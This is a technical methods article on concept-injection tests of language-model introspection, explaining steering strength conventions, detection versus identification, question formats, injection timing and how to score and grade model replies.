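# Testing whether a language model can name a concept injected into its activations: baselines, error bounds and telling a covert concept from a broken model

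## What an identification test measures, and why a low score is ambiguous

Concept injection tests whether a language model can report on its own internal state. A researcher picks a concept, such as "bread", adds a pattern representing it to the model's internal activations, and asks the model to name it. Because the researcher chose the concept, they know the right answer, which is rare when a model describes its own workings. The test measures how often the model names the concept correctly. A high rate is fairly easy to interpret, but low rates are common and their meaning is less clear.

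### Activations, concept vectors and injection

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the activation, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, and repeats the process. Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers and uses a list of 5,376 numbers for each token.

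One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space of 5,376 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, pushing the activation along the direction for bread tends to make the model write about bread. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for this kind of intervention, which adds vectors to the residual stream without changing the model's trained weights.

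A concept vector is a direction computed to stand for one concept. The usual recipe comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, took the mean, and subtracted it:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i$$

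Every $h$ comes from the same layer. The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts share, such as being a request and coming just before a reply. What remains should mostly represent bread, though Lindsey warns that a vector may also have unintended meanings for the model. A model that answers "kitchen" may therefore be responding accurately to a poor bread vector, but the test will still mark it wrong.

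Injection itself is one addition, repeated at each token from a chosen point onward:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The injection strength $\alpha$ means little unless we also know the length of the concept vector it multiplies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) mostly uses a strength of 4 at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B. Its concept vectors have an average length of 4,664, so a typical injection adds a vector about 18,700 long. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a variant that first scales the concept vector to length 1. On the same model, a strength of 4 would then add a vector of length 4, making the injection several thousand times weaker.

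A third convention measures strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, written $\|h\|$:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

With $c = 0.2$, the added vector is one fifth as long as the activation, in any model and at any layer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, argue for this version from measurements on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The length of their raw vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same raw coefficient made the relative strength of the injection more than twice as high in some models as in others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same formula token by token, on the grounds that a fixed strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. If a tester reports $\alpha$ without the lengths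 of the vector and the activation, readers can't tell how strong the injection was relative to the activation.

### Lindsey's experiment

Most later tests copy an experiment that Lindsey, at the AI company Anthropic, published in 2025. It uses a short scripted conversation that begins with the user claiming to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The script fixes the model's reply as "Ok." The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before this question and continues until the model finishes answering. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) keeps the wording almost unchanged for models that also take images, and adds a question about the main object in the picture.

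Lindsey drew 50 words at random, among them "dust", "bread" and "algorithms". He tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced through each model, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength (a cell). Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, and name the injected concept or something closely related. It also had to claim the detection before, or together with, the first mention of the concept.

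The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the concept from its own text. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", injected at a late layer, the model began with a denial, used the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. Anyone reading the reply up to that point could have made the same inference, so the trial counts as a failure.

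Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, or about ten trials in a cell of 50. For Opus 4.1, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. On 100 trials without any injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one. The difference between ten in 50 and none in 100 is unlikely to be luck, even though Lindsey picked the best cell from a sweep, so some information about the injection does reach the answer on some trials. The result is much less informative about the other 80% of trials.

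### Detection and identification

Lindsey's question covers both detection and identification. A model detects an injection if it reports one, whether or not it can say what the concept is. It identifies the concept if it correctly names it or picks it from a list.

A model can detect injections much more often than it correctly names the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. In Qwen3-235B, detection reached 53.9% of readable answers at the best layer, while correct naming never rose above 13.9% at any layer. Of the 4,733 replies that named a specific wrong concept, 3,542 named "apple". A guess that stays the same whatever the tester injects carries no information about the injection, and is instead a default answer that a model tends to give when it hasn't identified a concept.

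Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the two abilities are linked. Across 24 prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68). However, the paper found no significant correlation in two larger models, and Macar and colleagues found that detection peaks when they inject at middle layers, while identification improves toward late ones. On balance, it is safer to treat detection and identification as separate abilities unless a tester has shown otherwise for the model being tested.

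Identification also has a shortcut that detection lacks. Macar and colleagues point out that if a tester adds a "bread" direction at a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model outputs "bread". The injection may have just made the word more likely. A correct name therefore shows that information about the concept reached the answer, but not that the model recognised anything about its own state.

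Macar and colleagues define four rates to measure these separately. Each is a conditional probability, where the bar means "given" and $\land$ means "and".

| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{injection})$ |
| False alarms | $P(\text{detect} \mid \text{no injection})$ |
| Detection with correct naming | $P(\text{detect} \land \text{identify} \mid \text{injection})$ |
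| Prefilled naming | $P(\text{identify} \mid \text{prefill} \land \text{injection})$ |

A prefill is an opening that the tester writes for the model's answer, here "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model must continue the sentence by naming something. Macar and colleagues call the resulting rate forced identification.

The choice between the last two rates matters a lot when scores are low. At strength 2, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections and both detected and correctly named 4.6%, so it named the concept in about 43% of the cases it detected. The rate of detection with correct naming can't exceed the detection rate, so it is zero for a model that always answers "no", however much information about the concept the model's activations contain.

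Prefilled naming removes that ceiling. In tests on 100 concepts at strength 4, Gemma detected 39.5% of injections and named 57.7% of the concepts after the prefill. The researchers then reset a group of internal features that promote the answer "No" to the level they have without an injection. Detection fell to 10.1%, but prefilled naming fell only to 46.2%. Someone looking at detection alone would have thought that most of the information was gone. However, the prefill forces the model to produce a name even when it has no information about the concept, so it gives default answers, some of which will be right by chance.

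### What a score near zero can mean

One tester ran 14,040 prefilled trials on Qwen3-32B and got one correct answer (0.007%), while the same procedure on Gemma3-27B averaged 31.6%. Several quite different situations would produce Qwen3-32B's score, so it does not establish that the concepts were influencing the model and that it could not name them.

Researchers are usually interested in a low score as a sign of a **covert concept**. This means that the injection measurably changes a working model's behaviour, but identification stays within a margin the tester defined beforehand as negligible, on a test able to detect identification. Individual replies sometimes fit this pattern. With the vector for "ocean" injected, Claude once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Gemma3-27B never detected "irony", and in one denial it compared itself to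 "a character in a philosophical joke". The ocean reply is fairly convincing evidence that the concept had an effect. The irony reply is weaker evidence, because a model might well respond that way to such an odd question without any injection.

An **inert injection** changes neither the model's behaviour nor its answers. The strength may be too low, the layer may be wrong, or the vector may not represent the concept in that model. Lindsey found that plain denials were typical at low strengths and suggests that some of these concepts were too weak to notice. When an injection is inert, the model has nothing to name, so its failure to name the concept is no evidence about introspection. Gemma answered the "silk" vector with a denial that had no visible trace of silk. This fits an inert injection, but one short denial leaves little room for a concept to appear, and silk might still appear in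 a story.

Injecting a concept too strongly produces a **broken model**, one that can no longer answer questions it otherwise answers. Lindsey calls the symptoms "brain damage". In one example, a model given the vector for "vegetables" replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which didn't answer the question. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. Wu and colleagues measured a related pattern, in which the effect of an injection on their models rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate values, and then declined as stronger steering degraded the output. A sweep with coarse steps can therefore go from a strength that has no effect to one that breaks the model, and miss the useful range between them. The average identification rate would then be close to zero, but no strength in the sweep would have tested whether a working model can name a concept that is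 affecting it.

A **withheld answer** is information about the concept that the model carries and can use under some other question or readout, but does not state in the test at hand. ("Withheld" does not imply that the model intends to hide it.) Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give the clearest case, though it concerns detection. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability under injection rose to 39.9%, with false alarms at 0.8%. The injection was the same in both conditions, so the model did not lack the information when it was asked the plain question.

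Training can also raise detection. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to detect injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that were absent from its training, with no false alarms on clean trials. This is weaker evidence that the original model was withholding an answer, because fine-tuning changes the model. It shows that the activations contain something a model can learn to report, but not whether the original model could have used it.

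Finally, the **test may be too small or poorly designed**. If a model names the concept on 2% of trials, the chance of no correct answer in 50 trials is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Running more trials fixes this problem, but it doesn't fix a poor choice of concepts or a poor question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model pick from a list of nine concepts, using their most informative prompt, and they read its choice from a late layer. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and never identified "cats" or "bread". A tester who had used only cats and bread would have reported a complete failure, however many trials they ran.

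The test's format can also affect the result. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer template suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the yes-or-no question is confounded in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B, because an injection can push the model toward "yes" on unrelated questions too. In such a model, even a "yes" is weak evidence that it detected anything.

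These readings make different predictions about what a tester will see outside the identification score.

| Reading | Behaviour on an open task, such as a short story | Answers to the naming question | Unrelated questions, such as arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert concept | The concept shows | Readable, but wrong or a denial | As accurate as without injection |
| Inert injection | No change | Readable, and the same as without injection | As accurate as without injection |
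| Broken model | The concept floods the text, or the text falls apart | Often garbled, empty or off the question | Accuracy drops |
| Withheld answer | The concept may show | Readable, but wrong or a denial; better under another question or readout | As accurate as without injection |
| Test too small or too blunt | The concept may show | Readable, but too few, or in a form that hides what the model could report | As accurate as without injection |

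Checking the model's behaviour and asking it unrelated questions can often reveal an inert injection or a broken model. These checks can't distinguish a covert concept from a withheld answer, because in both cases the model works normally and the concept may visibly affect what it writes. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the question or read the activations directly. If this reveals no withheld answer, one becomes less likely, but only to the extent that the new questions and readouts could have detected it.

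## Choosing the question and the moment of injection

Many injection tests begin with a yes-or-no question because the answers are easy to score. However, an injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" to almost any question. Asking where the injection is, or which concept it carries, avoids this problem but creates others, some of which depend on whether the injection is still running while the model answers.

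### Why a yes-or-no question is a poor instrument

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues measured the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They showed the model a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and injected a concept vector only at that sentence's tokens. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence, and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO", which are the raw scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. Without any injection, the "YES" logit was 3.96 below the "NO" logit, which makes "NO" about 52 times as likely as "YES".

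At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19. After the researchers corrected for the model's initial preference, detection accuracy was 97.3%, against 50% for guessing. They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" If $D$ is the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, the part of the shift that is specific to the detection question is

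$$\left(D^{\text{injected}}_{\text{detection}} - D^{\text{clean}}_{\text{detection}}\right) - \left(D^{\text{injected}}_{\text{factual}} - D^{\text{clean}}_{\text{factual}}\right)$$

At layer 0 and strength 5, this difference is 3.19 − 3.22, or −0.03. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, it averaged −0.01, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The average is more informative than the correlation, which would be just as high if the shift on the detection question had been twice as large as the shift on the factual ones. The shifts were nearly equal on average, so the "yes" answers are no evidence that the model detected anything.

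Despite the 97.3%, the model still favoured "NO" by about two to one on average, because a shift of 3.19 doesn't overcome a gap of 3.96. From layer 8 onward, the injection pushed answers to both kinds of question slightly toward "NO". A tester who injected at layer 20 might therefore see fewer "yes" answers than without an injection and conclude that the model can't detect the injection. That would be a mistake, since the same shift appears when the question is whether the Earth is flat.

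Larger models seem less prone to this general shift. Lederman and Mahowald put 20 simple questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, with 750 injected trials per question in each model, and most answers hardly changed. Qwen said on 0.4% of trials that humans can breathe underwater. But the shift reappeared when the question resembled the detection question. The researchers told Qwen that they would give it the sensation of having hands on half of the trials, then asked whether it could feel them. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said yes 29% of the time. Under the same framing, it agreed on 16.3% of readable trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen's detection rate at that setting was higher than both, so the shift doesn't explain all of its detections, but a tester who had asked only the breathing question would have missed the shift.

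*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds some evidence that detection in Gemma3-27B is more than the injection pushing the model toward "yes". Macar and colleagues switched off the 200 features that most directly promote that answer, and detection stayed about the same. They also found that telling the model that injections were rare and that it should be cautious kept false alarms at zero with moderate detection. Asking only whether it noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, produced more false alarms and fewer detections. A tester who needs a detection rate should therefore ask about injection explicitly and measure the shift toward "yes" on closely matched questions.

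### Asking where, or how strongly

Hahami and colleagues also tried two questions that a model can't get right just by being more inclined to say "yes". In the first, sentence localisation, they gave Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences and injected a vector at the tokens of one of them. They began the model's reply so that the next token had to be a sentence number, and took the number with the highest logit as the answer. They repeated this with the same text until every sentence had been the target once. A model that always gives the same number, whether because it favours the number itself or because that sentence's content stands out, therefore scores exactly 10%.

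Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 with strength 5. The same model's "yes" answers had shown no sign of detection, so the yes-or-no question did not reveal information that was reaching the model's output.

The second question was which of two sentences had the stronger injected thought. The researchers injected the same concept at both sentences, for example at strength 7 in the first and 3 in the second, and asked the question. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. They subtracted the model's preference for "1" or "2" without an injection and averaged accuracy over both orders, so guessing gives 50%. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. Requiring a correct answer in both orders would be stricter and would lower the chance rate to 25%.

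Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later in the model. Localisation was at chance beyond layer 8, and strength comparisons averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30. Hahami and colleagues think the model needs several layers to carry the signal from the sentence to the answer. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, begin this quickly. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 shifted the final token's attention toward the injected sentence. An injection at layer 20 leaves far fewer layers for the rest of the process. Later injections may also simply have been weaker. The researchers scaled every vector to the same length, and activations usually grow longer with depth, so a vector at strength 5 is probably smaller relative to the activations at layer 20 than at layer 2.

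In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) narrowed the target from a sentence to a single token. Their prompt listed ten labelled tokens, and they injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They took the highest-scoring allowed answer at the first output position, before the model had written anything it could use as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right token on 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six sets of labels.

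These scores come from favourable conditions. For each model, the researchers picked the layer and strength with the best accuracy, which meant adding a vector three to six times as long as the activation. They kept only the 300 concepts that the model located best in preliminary trials. The scores show that a model can locate an injection, but accuracy would probably be lower for a typical concept at an ordinary strength.

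A model could also locate every injected sentence without any information that the concept was "origami". For a claim about identification, localisation is therefore most useful as a supporting check. It can show that an injection affected the model even when the model can't name the concept.

### Asking which concept

Prefilled naming is the most open form of the question because the model has to supply the word itself. It therefore tests whether information about the concept can reach an open answer.

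An open-ended question has no fixed chance rate, because the model can answer with any word. The score it gets by chance depends on how often its default answer happens to be right. If the model always says "apple", and "apple" is one of 50 equally frequent targets, it scores 2%. If "apple" isn't a target, it scores zero under exact matching. Two testers can therefore get different scores from the same uninformative answer because they chose different target words.

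In a closed-list test, the model instead picks the concept from fixed options. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list nine concepts and "no injection", give each a digit from 0 to 9, and ask the model to answer with a digit. They ask five times per trial, changing the order of the list each time, and average the results. They read the probability of each digit, discard "no injection", and rescale the other nine to add up to 100%. The chance level is then one in nine, or 11.1%.

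Having the model answer with a digit is a useful precaution, because an injection that makes the word "bread" likelier doesn't in itself make "2" likelier, and the number for bread changes from list to list. A list also helps when the model has usable information but would express it differently. A bread vector that leads to "kitchen" in an open answer may still lead to "bread" when the only alternatives are "death" and "programming". The usual problem with lists is that the model tends to pick certain options whatever the tester injects, as happened in this experiment.

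| Question | What above-chance accuracy shows | Nominal chance rate | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The answer depends on whether there was an injection | 50%, with equal numbers of injected and clean trials | The injection shifts answers to other questions too |
| Which of two is stronger | Information about strength reaches the answer | 50% | Preference for one position; no information about the concept |
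| Which of ten places | Information about location reaches the answer | 10% | Preference for some labels; no information about the concept |
| Prefilled naming | Information about the concept reaches an open answer | None fixed | Default answers; the vector may produce its own word |
| Closed list of nine | Information separates the concept from the other options | 11.1% | Some options attract answers regardless of the injection |

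### Designing a closed list

A longer list of options makes it easier to detect that a model has partial knowledge of the concept. Suppose a model knows the concept on 20% of trials and guesses on the rest. With two options, it will be right 60% of the time, or 12 times in 20 on average, and a model that only guesses will do at least that well about a quarter of the time. With ten options, it will be right 28% of the time, or between five and six times in 20, and a model that only guesses will get five or more right only about 4% of the time. With more than ten options, single digits can no longer label them all, and a model may find a long list harder to use for reasons unrelated to the injection.

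The similarity of the wrong options (the distractors) determines how precise the model's information must be. If the injected concept is "bread" and the model can tell only that it is a food, the model will always pick "bread" over "fear", "music" and "truth", but will have to guess if the distractors are "rice", "pasta" and "cheese". A low score on the list of foods therefore shows only that the model couldn't tell bread from other foods. It may still have had the general topic. To support a claim that no information reached the answer, the tester should use dissimilar distractors, because these give the model the best chance of success. If the model has any success with them, a second list with close distractors can measure how precise its information is.

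Shuffling the options keeps a model's preference for one number from becoming a preference for one concept. Five random orders don't fully achieve this with ten options, since each option appears in at most five of the ten places. Ten rotations of the list would put every option in every place once. The tester should also inject every concept equally often. A model that always answers "programming" scores 11.1% if each of nine concepts is the target equally often, but 33.3% if programming is the target on a third of the trials.

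Shuffling the labels can make the task harder as well as fairer. In the localisation test by Zou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B located 71.6% of injections when the ten tokens were labelled 0 to 9 in order, but 35.7% when the digits were shuffled. Gemma-3-12B fell from 84.2% to 62.4%. Both still did much better than chance, so they weren't relying only on a fixed link between position and digit. Part of the drop may have come from finding the right position but giving the wrong label. A tester can estimate the size of this effect by asking an ordinary question in the same format, such as which numbered word on the list is an animal.

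#### Whether to offer "none"

When the list of options includes "none", a correct answer requires the model both to report an injection and to choose the right option. Zou and colleagues found that these two steps depend on partly separate attention heads. In each model, a group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two later heads help select the position. When the researchers reset the group of 32 to its values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the later heads still supplied the location. A low score on such a list may therefore mean that the model had the information but defaulted to "none".

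One of their control experiments appears to contain an example. When they replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same relative strength, Qwen3-4B located only 0.84% of them. But it named a position on just 3.37% of trials, so a quarter of the positions it named were correct, compared with the tenth expected if they were unrelated to the injection. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar ratio (6.71% correct out of 24.90%), though Gemma-3-12B got none right. Zou and colleagues take the low totals as evidence that the models respond to concepts and not to disturbance in general. That seems right about whether the models report an injection. In two of the three models, however, some information about the location of a random disturbance seems to have survived, and the "none" answers mostly hid it.

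Allowing "None" as an answer also changes the chance rate. If a model names one of ten positions on a share $g$ of trials, and its choice is unrelated to the injection, it will be right on $g/10$ of all trials. With ordered digits, Qwen3-4B named a position on one of 30 clean prompts, so its chance rate was about 0.3%. With shuffled digits, Llama-3.1-8B did so on 26 of 30, for a chance rate of about 8.7%. Using a nominal 10% for both models would set Qwen's baseline far too high.

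Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compromise by offering the model "no injection" as an answer but leaving it out of the score. Suppose the model gives 90% to "no injection", 4% to bread and 6% to the other eight concepts together. After rescaling, bread has 4/10, or 40%, well above the 11.1% expected by chance. The model would still almost always answer "no injection", so the 40% reflects information in its probabilities, not how often it would say "bread". For identification, it is safest to report the concept's probability both before and after rescaling.

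#### Reading probabilities or sampling answers

A tester can let the model write an answer, or can read the probabilities of the allowed answers directly. Reading the probabilities takes much less computation when the effect is small. In the earlier case, where an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a tester would need roughly 39,000 sampled answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reading the probabilities takes one pass through the model per prompt. The tester still needs more prompts and concepts, because a single pass covers only one of each.

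Testers who read probabilities also have to decide how to turn them into a score. Suppose the correct option out of nine has a probability of 30% and the other eight have 8.75% each. If the tester counts the most probable option as the answer, the model is right every time. If the tester samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the model is right 30% of the time. Both scores are accurate, but only the second is the rate at which someone asking the model would get the right answer.

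If the tester considers only the allowed answers, a model that the injection has broken will still have a most probable digit, even if it would have written nonsense. The tester should therefore record the total probability of all the allowed answers before rescaling. If this total drops from 95% without an injection to 5% with one, the model has largely stopped answering the question, and its choice of digit means little.

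### When the injected vector supplies the word

One objection is that a model needs no self-knowledge to name an injected concept, because injecting a bread vector may simply make the word "bread" more likely, as described earlier.

The arithmetic is simple. A model computes the logit of each word by multiplying the final activation by a direction $u$ that belongs to that word. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the injected vector is still part of the total at the end. Leaving aside the final rescaling and the response of the later layers, the injection changes the logit of "bread" by

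$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_{\text{bread}} \approx \alpha\,(v_{\text{bread}} \cdot u_{\text{bread}})$$

If the result is 3, the odds of "bread" rise about twentyfold. This calculation involves nothing like noticing an injection. Macar and colleagues call the product $v \cdot u$ a concept's verbalizability, taking the largest value across spellings such as "Bread" and "bread". A tester can compute it before running any trials, then check whether correct names cluster among concepts with high values. If they do, the vectors may be supplying the words directly.

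Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for the broader problem that an intervention can produce a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the internal state the report describes. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the best existing test against this, because a bread vector has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. Hahami and colleagues accept the objection to naming and avoid it in their experiments. But their result for Llama-3.1-8B shows that a detection question is also vulnerable to bypassing, since a bread vector can still push a small model toward "yes".

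The timing of correct answers fits the objection. Lederman and Mahowald recorded how far into a reply Qwen3-235B first named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35. If the model had already identified the concept when it reported an injection, it is not obvious why the correct names would come so late. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model tends to guess "apple" early unless the continuing injection is strong enough to push it toward the right word.

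Another experiment replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." At layer 35, correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The model never claimed a detection on trials without an injection, so it wasn't treating the odd word as proof of one. But the word made the right answer much easier to produce, so a tester who wants an open naming score should keep the target out of the prompt. A closed list has to include the target, but it shows the model all the options on every trial, so the target gets no special advantage.

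### When to stop the injection

The most direct remedy is to stop injecting before the model answers, but this doesn't remove every effect of the injection. As the model processes each token, it stores intermediate results called keys and values at each layer, and later tokens use them through attention. The injection alters these results, so information about the concept can still reach the answer after the injection stops.

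Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject the concept vector during an opening user message and a fixed reply to it, then remove it before asking the question. The answer therefore can't come from a vector that is still steering the output. The model also can't infer the concept from its own altered text, because it didn't write the reply.

In Experiment 3, Lederman and Mahowald tested how stopping the injection before the reply affects Qwen3-235B's answers to the detection question. They started the injection just before the question and either continued it throughout the reply or stopped it at the question's last token. They counted exact matches for the concept word because the model that graded their earlier answers was sometimes too lenient.

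Stopping the injection early barely changed detection. The difference was not significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75, and was small at the other layers. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply at layers 50 to 90. The change was not significant at layers 20 to 40 and was borderline at layer 45.

For late injections, many correct mentions depended on the vector still being active while the model wrote, as the direct route predicts. Another possible explanation is that a late injection can affect later tokens only through the layers above it, and few layers remain above layer 80. A weaker trace might therefore reach the answer even if the model had some ability to recognise it. But this can't fully explain the result at layer 75, where detection persisted without the continuing injection, so some trace must have reached the answer. That trace was apparently enough for the model to report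 that something had happened, but often not enough for it to name the concept.

The results at layers 20 to 40 fit the direct-route explanation less well. Stopping the injection at those layers made no clear difference to how often the model mentioned the concept, so the mentions can't have depended much on continued injection. Mentions are also a loose measure of identification, because a denial that includes the word counts as a mention.

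Stopping the injection early doesn't prove that a correct answer is introspective. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them as effects of an injection. If the stored results make bread more prominent in the conversation, the model may pick "bread" from a list much as it would after reading a bread recipe. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that their design rules out a simple tendency to write the concept's name but not the persistence of the injected representation.

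The right timing depends on the claim.

| When the injection runs | What a correct name could come from | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| During the question and the whole answer | The active vector, stored traces, or the model's own earlier words | The model fails to name the concept even with every advantage |
| During the question, stopping before the answer | Stored traces, or the model's own earlier words | The model can name the concept without a continuing push |
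| During earlier, fixed text, stopping before the question | Stored traces | The model carries information about a past injection into a later answer |
| Only at selected sentences or tokens | Stored traces at those places | The model can locate or compare injections |

The second row includes the model's own words because an altered opening can influence the rest of the reply. A tester can exclude this effect by scoring only the first token of the answer, as Zou and colleagues do.

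To support a claim that a model can introspect, an experimenter should stop the injection early, because a correct answer during an active injection has too many other explanations. To support a claim that a concept is covert, the experimenter should keep the injection active while the model answers. An active vector makes its own word likelier, which helps the model name the concept. If identification still stays near zero, the failure is more convincing than it would be after an early stop, when the trace may have faded. However, a vector that is active throughout the answer is also more likely to garble it.

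The behavioural test must use the same injection timing as the naming test. Suppose the tester injects the concept "bread" while the model writes a short story, and the story fills up with bread. The tester then stops the injection and asks the model to name the concept, and the model gets it wrong. These results don't show that the concept was influencing the model while the model was unable to name it, because the influence might have ended before the model had to answer.

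## Scoring the answers, including empty and garbled ones

Some replies name the wrong concept, some deny that anything happened, and strong injections can leave many unreadable or blank. The tester has to decide how to count each kind before calculating a rate. When correct answers are rare, these decisions can change the rate by more than the effect under study.

### One class for every response

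The nine classes below suit an open question, including one where the model completes a prefilled answer. Every response goes into exactly one class. The examples assume that the injected concept is "bread". The last column gives the closest label in Lederman and Mahowald's scheme, in which a judge model first sorted replies into five coherence classes and then graded their claims.

| Class | What puts a response there | Example | Lederman and Mahowald's label |
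|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept | Names the target, an inflection or a synonym | "It is about bread." | Coherent, correct |
| Wrong concept | Names some other specific concept | "It is about an apple." | Coherent, wrong |
| Vague | Reports a thought without specific content | "Something warm and familiar." | Coherent, vague |
| Names nothing | Reports no injected thought, or skips the naming question | "I don't detect one." | Coherent, no detection or no answer |
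| Denies having thoughts | Rejects the idea that it has thoughts at all | "As an AI, I have no thoughts." | Denies introspection |
| Off task | Readable, but doesn't address the question | "A good loaf needs time to rise." | Off topic, or hallucination |
| Garbled | Broken or looping text that never declares an answer | "bread bread bread bread" | Garbled |
| Empty | No text | | None |
| Cut off | Hits the length limit before declaring an answer | "Yes, I do detect a thought, and it" | None |

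For an open question, the first five classes are valid responses. In a closed-list test, only an answer that picks an option is valid, so "I have no thoughts" would count as off task.

Lederman and Mahowald's scheme has no label for empty or truncated answers, so their judge would have to put these in another class, probably "garbled" or "off topic". Their rates exclude both classes and so would not change, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model had written nonsense or nothing. This matters because the remedies differ. Raising the length limit fixes a cut-off answer, but a blank one may come from a software fault or from an injection that made the model stop immediately.

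Length limits can also cut off correct answers, because correct names tend to come later in a reply than default answers. Lederman and Mahowald measured these timings in Qwen3-235B for injections at layer 35. Given their measurements, a limit of 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, would keep most of the wrong guesses and lose many of the right ones.

It also helps to separate two kinds of denial. "I don't detect one" is a claim about this trial, whereas "I have no thoughts" may be a stock reply that the model would give whatever the tester injected. If most of the answers are stock replies, the test mostly measures the model's habit of giving them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts.

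Finally, the tester should record separately, with the behavioural results, whether the target word appears anywhere in the response. Claude's denial with the remark about the calm ocean, for example, belongs under "names nothing", because the model never gave "ocean" as its answer.

### Rules for the judge

Most testers have a second language model grade the answers. Its instructions need to settle several cases in advance.

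The first rule is to score only the first answer the model gives. In one prefilled trial with "silk" injected, the model completed the sentence with "apple", described a red, round fruit, and then repeated "Silk" over and over. A judge that searches the whole text for the target would mark this correct. But the model had already answered "apple", and the repetition shows only that the silk vector was steering the text. The trial belongs under "wrong concept", with a note that the text later broke down.

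A reply that loops from its first word is harder to classify, since "bread bread bread" could be an answer or a sign that the model is broken. The table puts it under "garbled", which agrees with Macar and colleagues' judge instructions. Because this choice can hide correct answers, the tester should also report how many garbled replies contain the target.

Some replies offer more than one concept. With "poetry" injected, Claude Opus 4.1 said the thought seemed to be about "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" Lindsey gives this as an example of the model noticing the concept, but it is wrong if only the first answer counts. Counting only the first answer or accepting a later one is defensible if the tester chooses the rule beforehand and applies it to every trial. Allowing unlimited guesses raises the score a model can get by luck.

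The second rule is to reject words that are only related to the target. "Onion" is not a correct answer for "garlic", and "wristwatches" is not one for "wrists". Lederman and Mahowald told their judge to be "VERY lenient" and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow" or "hamburger" for "food". Their 821 concepts include "fruit", "juice", "lemon" and "cherry". With such lenient scoring, a model that says "apple" whatever the tester injects could be marked correct on all four.

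In *Did I See It or Think It?*, a judge model sorted 2,569 distinct pairs of concept and answer into "same", "related" and "unrelated". It labelled 236 pairs as the same and 774 as related, so accepting related words as correct would have more than quadrupled the number of matching pairs.

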